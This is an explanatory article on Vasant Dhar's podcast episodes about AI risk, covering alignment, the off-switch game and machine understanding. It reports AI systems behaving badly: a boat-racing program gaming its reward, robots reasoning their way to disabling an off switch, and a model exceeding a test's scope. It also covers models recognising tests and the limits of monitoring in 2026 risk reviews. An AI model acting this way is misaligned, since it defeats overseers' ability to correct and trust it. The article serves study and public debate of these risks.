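# Vasant Dhar's podcast conversations on AI risk and alignment

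## The podcast, its host and the episodes on AI risk

Vasant Dhar is a professor at New York University (NYU) who has worked on artificial intelligence since 1979. Since about the end of 2020 he has also hosted *Brave New World*, an interview podcast on how technology is changing people's lives. Most episodes have little to do with the dangers of AI, but in a handful Dhar talks with researchers who disagree sharply about those dangers. Some fear that people will lose control of the machines they build, while others think the machines lack the abilities that this would require. They disagree largely about whether engineers can give a machine human goals and whether programs such as ChatGPT understand anything. Dhar also worries that people may hand over control without noticing.

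### Dhar's career

Dhar came to AI more or less by accident. He had a degree in chemical engineering and had just started a doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh when fellow students asked him to help persuade a professor to teach a course on the subject. The professor was Harry Pople, who had built a program that diagnosed illnesses across internal medicine. Some forty years later, Dhar described the visit to the Indian podcaster Amit Varma in *Brave New World*, an episode of The Seen and the Unseen. A white-haired physician with a pipe was working through a case on a large screen while an assistant typed. When a question about pain in the lower left abdomen appeared on the screen, the physician asked why. The reply was that the findings so far fitted several hypotheses, and the answer would help to decide between the top two. Dhar could not see how a computer was doing this, and he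 resolved to spend his life on the subject.

Vasant Dhar was appointed at NYU's Stern School of Business in September 1983 and received his doctorate the following June, according to his curriculum vitae (Dhar, 2021). He was the first person to teach AI at the school, according to NYU Stern's *Thinking With Machines*. In the 1990s he worked for the bank Morgan Stanley and brought machine learning to Wall Street. In 1998 he founded SCT Capital Management, a hedge fund that makes its investment decisions "without human intervention", in the words of NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar is featured as one of 12 top AI professionals*. He has taught at NYU's Center for Data Science since 2012 and has directed its doctoral program.

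Dhar described a puzzle from his trading work to Gerry Baker on the *Wall Street Journal* podcast *Free Expression*. He trusts his trading programs with his money, though they are right between 50 and 54 percent of the time, yet he hesitates to take his hands off the wheel of a driverless car, which is right far more often. He explains the difference by the *cost of error*, his term for how much harm a wrong machine decision does. A losing trade costs little when thousands of others can offset it, whereas a driving mistake can kill. He decides when to trust a machine by considering both how often it errs and how much harm its errors do.

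The same question runs through his book *Thinking With Machines*, which Wiley published in November 2025 with a foreword by the business commentator Scott Galloway. The press release, Business Wire's *AI Pioneer Vasant Dhar Releases Groundbreaking New Book*, presents it as a framework for deciding when to trust AI. The book is for general readers (Dhar included "grandma" when he listed its intended readers to Baker), and catastrophe is only one of its subjects. The questions on his faculty page, NYU Stern's *Vasant Dhar*, include whether AI will outsmart everyone and "assume control", whether it will make people smarter or dumber, and whether teachers should encourage its use.

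### Four periods of AI

Dhar bases his view of the risks on a history of the field. In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, 2023), he borrows from Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described science as long periods of routine work interrupted by occasional revolutions. In Dhar's version, each period of AI runs into a bottleneck, and the next begins when somebody finds a way around it.

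The period of *expert systems* lasted from the late 1960s to the late 1980s. Specialists explained what they knew, programmers wrote it as "if this, then that" rules, and a separate program applied the rules to each case. Pople's diagnostic program belongs to this period, though it stored its knowledge as a web of links between diseases and symptoms. Getting the knowledge out of the experts could take years or even decades. The finished systems were brittle and often failed at common-sense reasoning.

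Starting in the late 1980s and the 1990s, *machine learning* derived the rules from data. To predict pneumonia, for example, researchers collected records of patients with and without it, and an algorithm searched for the relationships that minimized its prediction errors. People still had to prepare the data, because the algorithm could not use a scan until someone had turned it into entries such as "inflammation".

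*Deep learning* removed most of that work. It uses networks of simple computing units, stacked in many layers, that take in nearly raw images, sound or text. In a vision network, the layers nearest the input respond to lines and colors, and later layers combine these into windows, doors and street signs.

Dhar calls the present period *general intelligence*. He means a connected set of mental skills that carries over from one task to another, whereas many people use similar words for a machine that equals humans at everything. In 2023 he still ranked machines below people for common sense. The systems he has in mind are large language models, which are programs trained to predict text that can then answer questions, write and act on instructions. During training, the program receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the program's billions of internal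 numbers, or weights, to make the right continuation more likely, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of writing. To use context, the model computes how strongly each part of the text bears on every other part. This is how it can work out that "it" means the road in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was wet" and the chicken when the last word is "tired". Companies then train the model further on people's judgments of its answers, to make those answers more acceptable.

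Dhar told Baker it was "pure serendipity" that guessing the next word produced anything like general intelligence. Completing sentences fluently turned out to require a good deal of knowledge about the world, and the internet held enough writing to supply it. In the 2023 paper he credits a version of this idea to the computer scientist Samuel Bowman, who had been a guest on the podcast a few months earlier. Several of his other guests disagree about whether such knowledge amounts to understanding. For Dhar, the practical result is that the line between expertise and common sense has disappeared. He had once spent several months at a laboratory in Texas where Doug Lenat was trying to teach a computer common sense by hand, an effort he remembers as "a colossal flop".

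### Why the fourth period changed the questions about risk

When a program did only one job, people could measure how often it got that job wrong. A hospital, for example, could check a pneumonia predictor against its own patients. A language model has no fixed list of tasks, so its makers cannot test it on everything somebody might ask. It may also give different answers to the same question on different days, which Dhar notes we expect of people but not of machines. He told Baker that its designers built it to produce text that makes sense, not to be truthful, and that they correct falsehoods afterward.

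Neural networks are also harder to inspect than expert systems. An expert system kept each piece of knowledge in its own rule, where a programmer could read it, but a neural network spreads knowledge over its weights, where nobody can simply look it up. The program that impressed Dhar in 1979 could give the reason for its question because someone had written the reasoning down. Modern systems are trained on far more cases than any physician has seen, but Dhar considers their ability to explain themselves very limited.

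Dhar then argues that this opacity creates an existential risk. If people give an AI the goal "save the planet", they cannot know what smaller goals it will set itself, and it might conclude that humans are the chief threat and should be contained or eliminated. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom for this argument, along with two writers who had already been on his podcast, Stuart Russell and Brian Christian.

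The step from opacity to extinction is too quick. Dhar himself says that neural networks were hard to interpret well before ChatGPT, and nobody worried that a program for sorting X-rays was making secret plans. Newer systems have a broader range of abilities, and people give them open-ended goals. Opacity matters because it makes a bad plan harder to detect, but the system must first be able to plan. In his paper, Dhar names all of these factors without saying how much each contributes to the danger, and his guests disagree on roughly that question.

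*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what people want it to. In the passage about the planet, Dhar uses "the alignment problem" more narrowly, to mean the difficulty of telling whether a machine's hidden goals match ours. These problems are different because a company might train a well-behaved system and still be unable to prove that it is well-behaved.

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems. Neither implies the other. An engineered plague could kill everyone while people still controlled every computer, and a firm could lose control of its billing software and suffer no more than a bad year. People who fear the worst usually imagine a badly aligned system becoming capable enough to resist correction and then doing irreversible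 harm.

### The podcast

*Brave New World* began as a project of the Data Governance Network, an Indian network of policy researchers, with Varma as its producer. He introduced the show to his own listeners around the end of 2020. NYU Stern's *Brave New World* (2021) describes the show's subject as "the transformation of humanity by machines in the post-COVID era" and also mentions work, health, faith, emotional well-being, government, democracy and freedom, but not AI risk. The first nineteen guests named by the NYU Center for Data Science include the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Of the nineteen, only LeCun and Christian appear in the table below.

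Episodes usually run a little over an hour. New ones came out every two weeks until the spring of 2024 and roughly once a month after that. My Podcast Data's *Brave New World* gives an average of one episode every eighteen days for the first hundred episodes.

Fourteen of the roughly one hundred episodes bear on the debate about AI risk, a generous count that includes driverless cars and Dhar's talk about his own book. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Brave New World* and the show's hosting page, Brave New World (2023), give exact dates for some of them. The other dates can be estimated from the episode numbers and the dates of neighboring episodes.

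| Episode | Guest | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | LeCun | About 2021 | Machine understanding and danger |
| 13 | Christian | About 2021 | Alignment |
| 20 | Russell | About 2021 | Alignment and control |
| 58 | Bowman | Early 2023 | Alignment of language models |
| 60 | Millière | April 20, 2023 | Whether ChatGPT understands |
| 67 | Pavlick | Between April and November 2023 | Machine understanding |
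| 68 | Smith | Between April and November 2023 | Machine understanding |
| 89 | Cummings | November 14, 2024 | Safety of driverless cars |
| 98 | Shneiderman | August 14, 2025 | Whether AI is intelligent |
| 99 | Dhar, interviewed by Joel Roberts | September 12, 2025 | Dhar's book |
| 102 | Pentland | After December 11, 2025 | Human control |
| 103 | Sinha | After December 11, 2025 | Human control |
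| 103 (number repeated) | Bottou | After December 11, 2025 | Machine understanding |
| – | Christakis | May 14, 2026 | Machines in human groups |

The episodes on AI risk are clustered. Thirty-seven episodes separate Russell from Bowman, who appeared in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and three more guests discussed the subject within the next ten episodes. Of the twenty episodes from number 72 to number 91 (November 2023 to January 2025), only the one with the engineer Missy Cummings is about AI safety, while two are about the sense of smell. Dhar evidently hosts a show about technology and society that turns to AI risk now and then, so it would be a mistake to read the series as one long argument.

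The latest episode in the table is unusual in its focus on human behavior. Dhar's guest, Nicholas Christakis, studies how machines placed among people change the way those people cooperate and trust one another, according to a description of the conversation by his research group, the Human Nature Lab (2026). This question arises even if the machines have no goals of their own.

### The record of the conversations

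The recordings are public, but the notes for a typical episode contain only a sentence or two of introduction and a reading list. The Brave New World notes for Raphaël Millière's episode include the question of whether ChatGPT understands what it is telling us, the promise of a discussion, and links to his profiles, but not his answer. The notes for Cummings, in the My Podcast Data catalogue, link to articles about California's ban on the Cruise robotaxis and about a driver who died testing the limits of his Tesla, so road accidents probably came up. Those for the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman contain more than thirty links, including ones for Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could take control, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. These links do not show whether Dhar and Shneiderman discussed each person at length or only in passing, or which side either of them took. For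 episode 99, in which Dhar answers the questions, My Podcast Data lists only a title, a date and a running time.

Transcripts would provide more evidence, and the podcast app Metacast advertises them for every episode of *Brave New World*. But automatic transcripts need checking against the audio. The transcript of Varma's interview has "Popol" for Pople, and the published text of the conversation with Baker has "Doug Leonard" for Doug Lenat. Both interviews are from other people's shows. They are good evidence of what Dhar thinks, but not of how he responded to Russell or LeCun on his own podcast.

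The guests' own books and papers are often the fullest source for their reasoning. But LeCun and Russell recorded their episodes before ChatGPT existed, and what either of them wrote in 2024 may differ from what he told Dhar in 2021.

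## Whether machines can be given human goals and kept under control

Three of Dhar's guests work on the difficulty of giving a machine human goals. The writer Brian Christian, who came on the show in 2021, explains how a program can reach the goal people stated but miss the one they meant. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who appeared seven episodes later, thinks engineers should stop giving machines fixed goals. Samuel Bowman, Dhar's colleague at NYU, appeared in early 2023, when the newest systems were language models whose behavior nobody had written down in advance. The guests explain their reasoning in their books, papers and interviews with other hosts. Dhar explains his in a 2023 paper, which he finished a few months after Bowman's visit and which cites all three guests.

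### The goal people state and the goal they mean

Christian published *The Alignment Problem* in 2020. The notes for his interview on the podcast Tech Refactored describe the problem as arising when "what we intend to teach machines to do, isn't what they do." One of his examples is a boat race in a video game. OpenAI researchers trained a program to play it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them and gradually shifts toward those that earn more. They wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but they rewarded the game's score, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The program found a group of targets that kept reappearing and circled around them indefinitely. According to Towards Data Science, another podcast that interviewed Christian, this involved ramming obstacles and driving the wrong way around parts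 of the circuit.

Reinforcement learning is meant to find behavior that scores well, and it had done that. Human players already know that the point is to win, so for them the score is a fair measure of the race, but the program had only the score to go on. A weaker program would probably never have found the loop, so in this case better learning made the result worse.

In a game, this is easy to fix. Somebody sees the boat going in circles and changes the reward, and the mistake wastes a few hours of computing. In Dhar's terms, the cost of error is low. It is much harder to write a score for a healthy economy or a good life, which people have tried to measure for centuries with little success, as the Towards Data Science notes point out. Christian's argument also doesn't depend on a machine lying to anyone. His interview with Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*,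 covers why he is not that worried about explicit deception.

Dhar instead attributes the danger to sub-goals that people cannot see, as in his example of an AI told to "save the planet". But the goal is also badly stated, because nobody who asks for this wants a planet without people. Engineers who could read the sub-goals would discover the mistake sooner, but they would still have to work out what to ask for instead.

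### From a fixed goal to a blocked off switch

Russell argues that a mistake in the goal might be hard to correct later. Suppose a capable robot has the single, fixed goal of fetching coffee and ranks plans by how likely they are to get the coffee delivered. If somebody switches it off along the way, the coffee won't arrive. If the robot can foresee this and can disable the switch, a plan that begins by doing so ranks higher than one that leaves the switch alone. Russell summarizes this as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line quoted in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote.

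By the same comparison, a plan that gathers more resources often beats one that makes do with less, because money, electricity and computing power are useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general case in 2008. The robot can resist being switched off without fearing death or wanting power, because it is less likely to reach its goal if it is switched off. But it does need to plan well and to have a model of the world that includes the switch and the person beside it.

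Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with Facebook's AI expert, Yann LeCun, for the opposing view that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Under the coffee argument, however, anyone who gives a machine a goal it can reach only while running has unknowingly programmed it to preserve itself.

In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell proposes replacing a machine's fixed goal with the sole purpose of realizing human preferences. He compares this with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the third of which orders a robot to protect its own existence. Russell considers that law unnecessary because a machine that serves people will protect itself as far as this helps them. He also proposes that the machine start out uncertain about people's preferences and learn about them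 from what people do. He explained this idea to Sean Carroll as well, in Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* tests whether uncertainty would make a machine accept correction. The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot moves first and is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to benefit the human but does not know how much the action is worth to her.

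Suppose the robot estimates an 80 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. The human knows which value is correct and chooses accordingly.

| Robot's move | Result if the action helps | Result if the action harms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 8 |

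Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Waiting yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the human vetoes the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does better by leaving its switch alone, even though it estimates that the action is probably good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any belief the robot might hold. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is the smaller of the average benefit the human lets through (here 0.8 × 10 = 8) and the average harm she blocks (0.2 × 20 = 4). If the human chooses rationally, this advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both benefit and harm are possible. The same reasoning applies to any free, reliable information, which can improve a decision but cannot make it worse.

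The expected harm that the human prevents is the chance of a mistake multiplied by its size. Dhar weighs the same two quantities when he decides whether to trust a machine. Russell in effect proposes that the machine estimate this harm for its own mistakes and hand the decision to the human when the result is large.

The result also depends on a human's reach for the switch being evidence that the action is probably bad, and on the robot treating it that way. If the robot regarded the human as a random hazard, like lightning, that shuts it down half the time, waiting would be worth only half of 4, and it would do better to act at once.

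### Where the result fails

The game is less reassuring once it allows for human mistakes. Suppose the human in the example makes the wrong choice some fraction of the time, at the same rate whether the action is good or bad. Each extra 10 percentage points of error reduces the value of waiting by 1.2. If she errs more than a third of the time, waiting is worth less than 4 and the robot should bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

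They model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and they assume that the robot's belief follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions as typically unrealistic and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of human error.

A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human, and it risks losing the 10 by waiting for an imperfect one. The problem begins well before complete certainty. If the robot learns more and lowers its estimate of the chance of harm from 20 percent to 1 percent, a human who errs even 2 percent of the time is no longer worth waiting for. This is fine if the robot is right, but if it is confident and wrong, it will treat the person reaching for the switch as mistaken.

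Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want will keep asking and get little done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows with the number of possible actions. The best level of uncertainty is the one the evidence supports, and designers have to get it right in advance.

The human in the example also knows everything relevant about the action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the robot and the human each see only part of the situation, which gives the robot new reasons to disable the switch. For example, a program might have information that certain files are backed up and propose to delete them. A sensible person who does not know about the backup would stop it, and the program can predict that. Advanced systems will often have information that their supervisors lack, so this is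 probably a more serious problem than the toddler case. The original game also has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch first, find out more and then decide for itself.

A larger difficulty, which the mathematics does not address, is that engineers would still have to build the robot the game assumes. Every number in the table is a value to the human, so the robot's only goal in the game is already to increase that value. The game shows how such a robot would behave. Dhar's paper does not discuss Russell's remedy.

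### Language models and human feedback

Language models are a concrete case of the building problem, because their makers do not write down a goal of the kind that Russell criticizes. Programmers specify a network and a rule for adjusting it, and training then sets the billions of weights that produce its behavior. Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (April 2023) listed what researchers did and did not know about these models at the time. He was then running a research group at Anthropic and teaching at NYU.

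Two items on his list explain why developers could not predict a model's behavior from its design. Models become more capable in a predictable way as companies spend more on them, but many important behaviors appear unpredictably. Dhar's paper describes the "scaling laws", by which a model gets better at guessing the next word as its size, data and computing power increase. A company can forecast this average improvement before it trains the model, but it cannot forecast from it whether the model will be able to write working software or persuade someone. Experts also could not yet interpret a model's inner workings to find out. Bowman adds that brief interactions with a model are often misleading, so a short trial would not settle the matter either.

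Companies steer models mainly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare different answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers receive higher predicted ratings. This made models far more polite and useful, but Bowman concluded in 2023 that no technique could reliably steer them. He also warned that a model need not express the values of its creators or of the text it learned from. Dhar agrees, writing that guardrails of this kind "don't always work as intended".

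The method follows Russell in treating human choices as evidence of what people want. But the predicted rating then becomes a fixed score, which puts the language model in the same position as the boat. The model earns points for answers that people approve of, which are usually good but sometimes only look good. A rater with five minutes to compare two summaries of a 400-page contract may well prefer the fluent one, even if it gets a crucial clause wrong, and the training will then reward the error.

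This problem gets worse as models improve. Bowman also points out that models can outperform humans on a task, so the rater may know less than the system she is rating. In the off-switch game, this corresponds to a human whose error rate rises along with the robot's confidence.

Bowman and colleagues had worked on a possible answer in a 2022 paper on *scalable oversight*, which means supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. They gave people difficult questions and a chatbot that was often wrong. People who could question the chatbot did better than it did alone, and better than they did without it. This is encouraging, but the experimenters had an answer key, which the supervisors of a system doing original research would not have.

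Dhar leaves open whether present methods can make AI truthful and explainable, or whether that will take a new approach or a combination of present methods with the older rule-based one. He calls trust and alignment "disconcertingly unaddressed" and counts them among the most pressing problems humanity faces. His views in the paper are therefore close to those of all three guests on the danger, but further from Russell's on whether anyone has the outline of a solution.

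### The evidence in 2026

By 2026, models that act on their own had made the worry about stated goals less hypothetical. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access and ran it without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

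Dhar wrote in 2023 that it is "impossible to determine" whether a machine's hidden goals match ours. Companies now try to estimate this. One of the first attempts, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), judged that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe.

Anthropic has published further risk reports since then. In its 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at doing harmful things undetected. It also considers it very unlikely that they are severely misaligned in all situations and that it has failed to notice. If a model is misaligned only in particular situations, Anthropic expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the harm. The report includes Claude's review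 of the assessment, though Claude is Anthropic's own model. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, a model may recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and good behavior in a test is weak evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they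 also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, checked its argument without testing the models, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

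If the risk is low for the reason they give, that a model could not bring about a catastrophe, then the low risk is no evidence that anyone has succeeded in giving the model human goals. That reason also weakens as models become more capable. In November METR reviewed another part of the same report, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research, this time with extensive access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

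## Whether language models understand, and what that says about danger

METR's reviewers judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because of what the models could not do. Some of Dhar's guests think language models lack something more basic, which they call understanding or intelligence. People often conclude from this that such programs cannot be dangerous, but that follows only if a machine must understand what it is doing before it can do serious harm.

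Whether this is true depends on what understanding means. Some people mean the conscious grasp that a person has of a sentence. Others mean working knowledge of how things in the world are related, good enough to predict what will happen next. Russell's coffee robot needs only enough working knowledge to foresee being switched off, whether or not it experiences anything. To show that language models could never take control, a skeptic would have to show that they lack working knowledge or cannot plan with it. Even then, the models could do harm if people trusted them.

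### Dhar on knowledge and truth

Dhar thinks the models have working knowledge. He told Baker that the effort to complete sentences had produced "an understanding of the world and how we express ourselves". For example, a program can better continue a sentence about a glass falling onto a stone floor if it has learned that glass breaks. But training rewards likely continuations, which may be false. Because companies correct falsehoods only after this training, Dhar calls truth "an afterthought".

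This is why Dhar finds "hallucination" a misnomer. The word implies that a model normally perceives the facts and occasionally sees something that isn't there. In his view, the model makes everything up, and the same process produces both its true and false sentences. BLOG@CACM's *Fantasy, the Restrained AI Cousin of Hallucination* suggests "confabulation" as a better word, meaning a plausible story that fills the gaps between known facts.

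Dhar is less consistent about understanding. In the same interview he mentions a boy who believed that a chatbot was encouraging him to kill himself so that they could live together, and says the chatbot "had no idea what it was talking about." He can hold both views if the chatbot had learned how such conversations usually go but did not grasp what was at stake in this one. Its lack of comprehension was part of the danger, so the case also counts against the idea that a machine without understanding is harmless.

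Dhar has seen in his own work how uneven this knowledge is. He has described a program designed to think like his NYU colleague Aswath Damodaran, an expert on valuing companies. *DBOT* (2025), the paper on that project, says that current AI knows "quite a bit about everything", but it also describes decisions that flip after tiny changes in the wording of a request. An analyst who understood a company would not change her mind about it because someone reworded a question. In 2023 Dhar compared using these systems to talking with an intelligent person whom you can't always trust.

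### What a model might miss by learning from text

Yann LeCun's 2021 episode was titled "The Nature of Intelligence". In *AI and the Limits of Language* (2022), he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on words alone would never approximate human understanding, however long it was trained, because much of what people know is not in words. LeCun gave an example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too, which is so obvious that hardly anybody writes it down. LeCun predicted that even a vastly larger version of the models of the time would not learn this from text.

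If he is right, that affects how dangerous these machines are. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun describes a *world model*, the part of a machine that predicts the results of its possible actions. A machine without one could not work out that disabling its off switch would keep it running. But the paper is a plan for building world models, so any reassurance would last only until somebody succeeded. LeCun would then have to rely on his separate argument that nobody is designing these machines to be evil.

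Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, came on the show on September 7, 2023. The Brave New World notes for her episode link to her paper *Symbols and Grounding in Large Language Models* (2023), which answers two common reasons for denying that language models could resemble human language users. One is that the models have no built-in symbols like those in expert systems. The other is that their words have no *grounding*, or connection to the things they refer to. Pavlick thinks the evidence has weakened both objections, but that it is too early to conclude either way.

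An earlier experiment shows why. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Pavlick gave models small grids drawn in text, with a few examples of what a word such as "left" meant in them. They tested whether the models could then use related words, such as "right", that the examples had not covered. The smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 often succeeded. It had apparently learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect them to a grid. A text grid is far simpler than a kitchen, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that text teaches a model nothing about space.

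The philosopher Raphaël Millière's Brave New World episode came out in April 2023. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), he and Cameron Buckner criticize a common argument in this debate, that a system cannot have some ability because a simpler description of its workings is also true. They call this the "redescription fallacy". A language model predicts the next word, just as a brain sends electrical signals, but neither description is enough to determine what the whole system can do. Researchers have to look inside to find out. Pavlick was doing this kind of work in 2025, when Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2025) interviewed her about how models process language compared with people. The interview's introduction calls the models black boxes that cannot communicate the reasons for their decisions.

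Dhar's claim that sentence completion forced the models to learn about the world fits Pavlick's experiment better than LeCun's prediction. But Dhar shares some of LeCun's interest in learning from the senses. He told Baker that machines will increasingly learn by moving around and combining sight, touch and smell, as people do.

### Gary Smith's case against a takeover

The economist Gary Smith, of Pomona College, is the most dismissive of the guests. In the Brave New World notes for his September 21, 2023 episode, he answers "Not a chance" to whether big data and "scary AI" will take over the world, and adds that the human brain is special.

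Smith's argument in these books starts from statistics. Computers are very good at finding patterns, but a large dataset contains many patterns that arise by chance. Suppose a program tests 1,000 possible patterns, of which 10 are real, using a standard that lets a meaningless one through 5 percent of the time. About 50 meaningless patterns will pass, along with at most 10 real ones. A person can reject some of the 50 because she knows what the numbers refer to and that, for example, rainfall in a distant village can't affect a company's share price. The program has only the numbers, and more data gives it more coincidences to find.

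On this view, a language model does the same with words. It finds which words go together without knowing what they mean, so it can't tell a sound argument from one that merely resembles sound arguments. Taking control of the world would require a long plan in conditions nobody has met before, where patterns from old text may no longer hold, so a takeover would be far-fetched for a machine with this weakness.

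The statistical part of this is sound, and Dhar's experience supports it. After decades of algorithmic trading, he expects no program to predict financial markets correctly much more than 53 percent of the time. He disagrees with Smith about common sense, because he thinks language models have acquired much of the background knowledge that earlier programs lacked. If they have, they can reject the village rainfall for the same reason a person would.

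Smith's forecast of "not a chance" is about machines seizing power, and his reason for it also leads him to expect harm from AI. In *The AI Delusion* (2018) he argues that the real danger is people believing that computers are smarter than they are and letting them make important decisions. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar concern about models that give fluent, emotionally compelling answers without direct access to truth and are already involved in high-stakes decisions.

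Smith also discussed investment in AI as a guest on Intelligent Design the Future's *The Evaporating Promise of AGI*, where the host compared it with the dot-com boom and earlier bubbles. But a crash would be weak evidence about whether language models understand or are dangerous. Many internet companies failed after 2000, and the internet still kept changing how people live.

Ben Shneiderman, whose August 2025 episode was titled "There's no I in AI", doubts that machines are intelligent but still supports strict controls on them. He says in Experiencing Data's *Beyond Data Science* that "there's no such thing as an autonomous device", and he wants independent bodies, which he compares to zoning boards, to oversee privately built AI. He argues in his book *Human-Centered AI* for designs that give people control over technology, according to New Books Network's *Human-Centered AI*.

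The reading list for his episode includes METR's 2025 experiment on AI-assisted coding. Sixteen experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. This was good evidence of misplaced trust but is a poor guide to what models can do now. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) was reporting that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

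### Bottou's fiction machine

Léon Bottou, a machine-learning researcher who spent years at Meta before joining the Flatiron Institute in 2026, appeared on the podcast that March. He and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems had already published their account of language models in *Borges and AI* (2023). They ask the reader to imagine a collection of every text that a person could read and at least superficially follow, including texts nobody has written. A machine starts with a few words on a paper tape. It picks at random a place in the collection where those words occur and prints the next word on the tape. Then it does the same with the longer text. They call this a perfect language model. Turning it into a chatbot requires only a special marker that gives the user a turn.

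Suppose 100 texts in a small collection contain the words "the capital of Australia is", and 80 continue with "Canberra" and 20 with "Sydney". The machine will print "Sydney" one time in five, and it is working correctly when it does. If the tape already describes a hopeless quiz show contestant, "Sydney" becomes more likely, because more of the matching texts contain wrong answers. The machine has to follow what makes sense in the story, which is a kind of knowledge, but a separate one from knowing what is true. Bottou and Schölkopf write that neither truth nor intention matters to its operation, "only narrative necessity".

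No computer can hold an infinite collection, so real models approximate it. To explain how, Bottou and Schölkopf use an idea from the linguist Zellig Harris, who argued that all English sentences could come from a small number of basic forms through clearly defined changes. These changes include replacing a word, shifting the tense or retelling a passage in another character's voice. A model learns such forms and changes during training and can then combine them to answer a request that nobody has made before.

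Dhar adopted the phrase soon afterward. In *AI as a Fiction Machine* (Psychology Today, March 20, 2026), he credits Bottou with the view that these machines can converse well about situations far from their training data. Dhar says this is because they have learned "general structures of language that transfer to new situations". He had told Baker much the same about truth before the episode, so Bottou seems to have given him a better image for a view he already held.

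In *The Fiction Machine*, Bottou and Schölkopf (2025) call a language model a fiction machine, and they mean it partly as praise. To understand why an army won a battle, a historian has to imagine what would have happened if the general had chosen differently or the weather had been better, which nobody can look up because it never happened. The paper concludes that people are fiction machines too.

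Their account also allows for plenty of danger. One of their examples is a military system that fires real missiles in response to an imaginary threat. They fear even more that people will mistake the fiction machine for an intelligence that can think for them, while others influence what it writes.

### The curse of alignment

*The Fiction Machine* also discusses what Bottou and Schölkopf call the *curse of alignment*. In their summary of the article, they complain that companies work hard to make models meet our expectations and to eliminate hallucinations, while ignoring that the ability to make up stories is key to intelligence. They use "alignment" to mean steering what a model writes, which is narrower than making an AI system pursue what people want.

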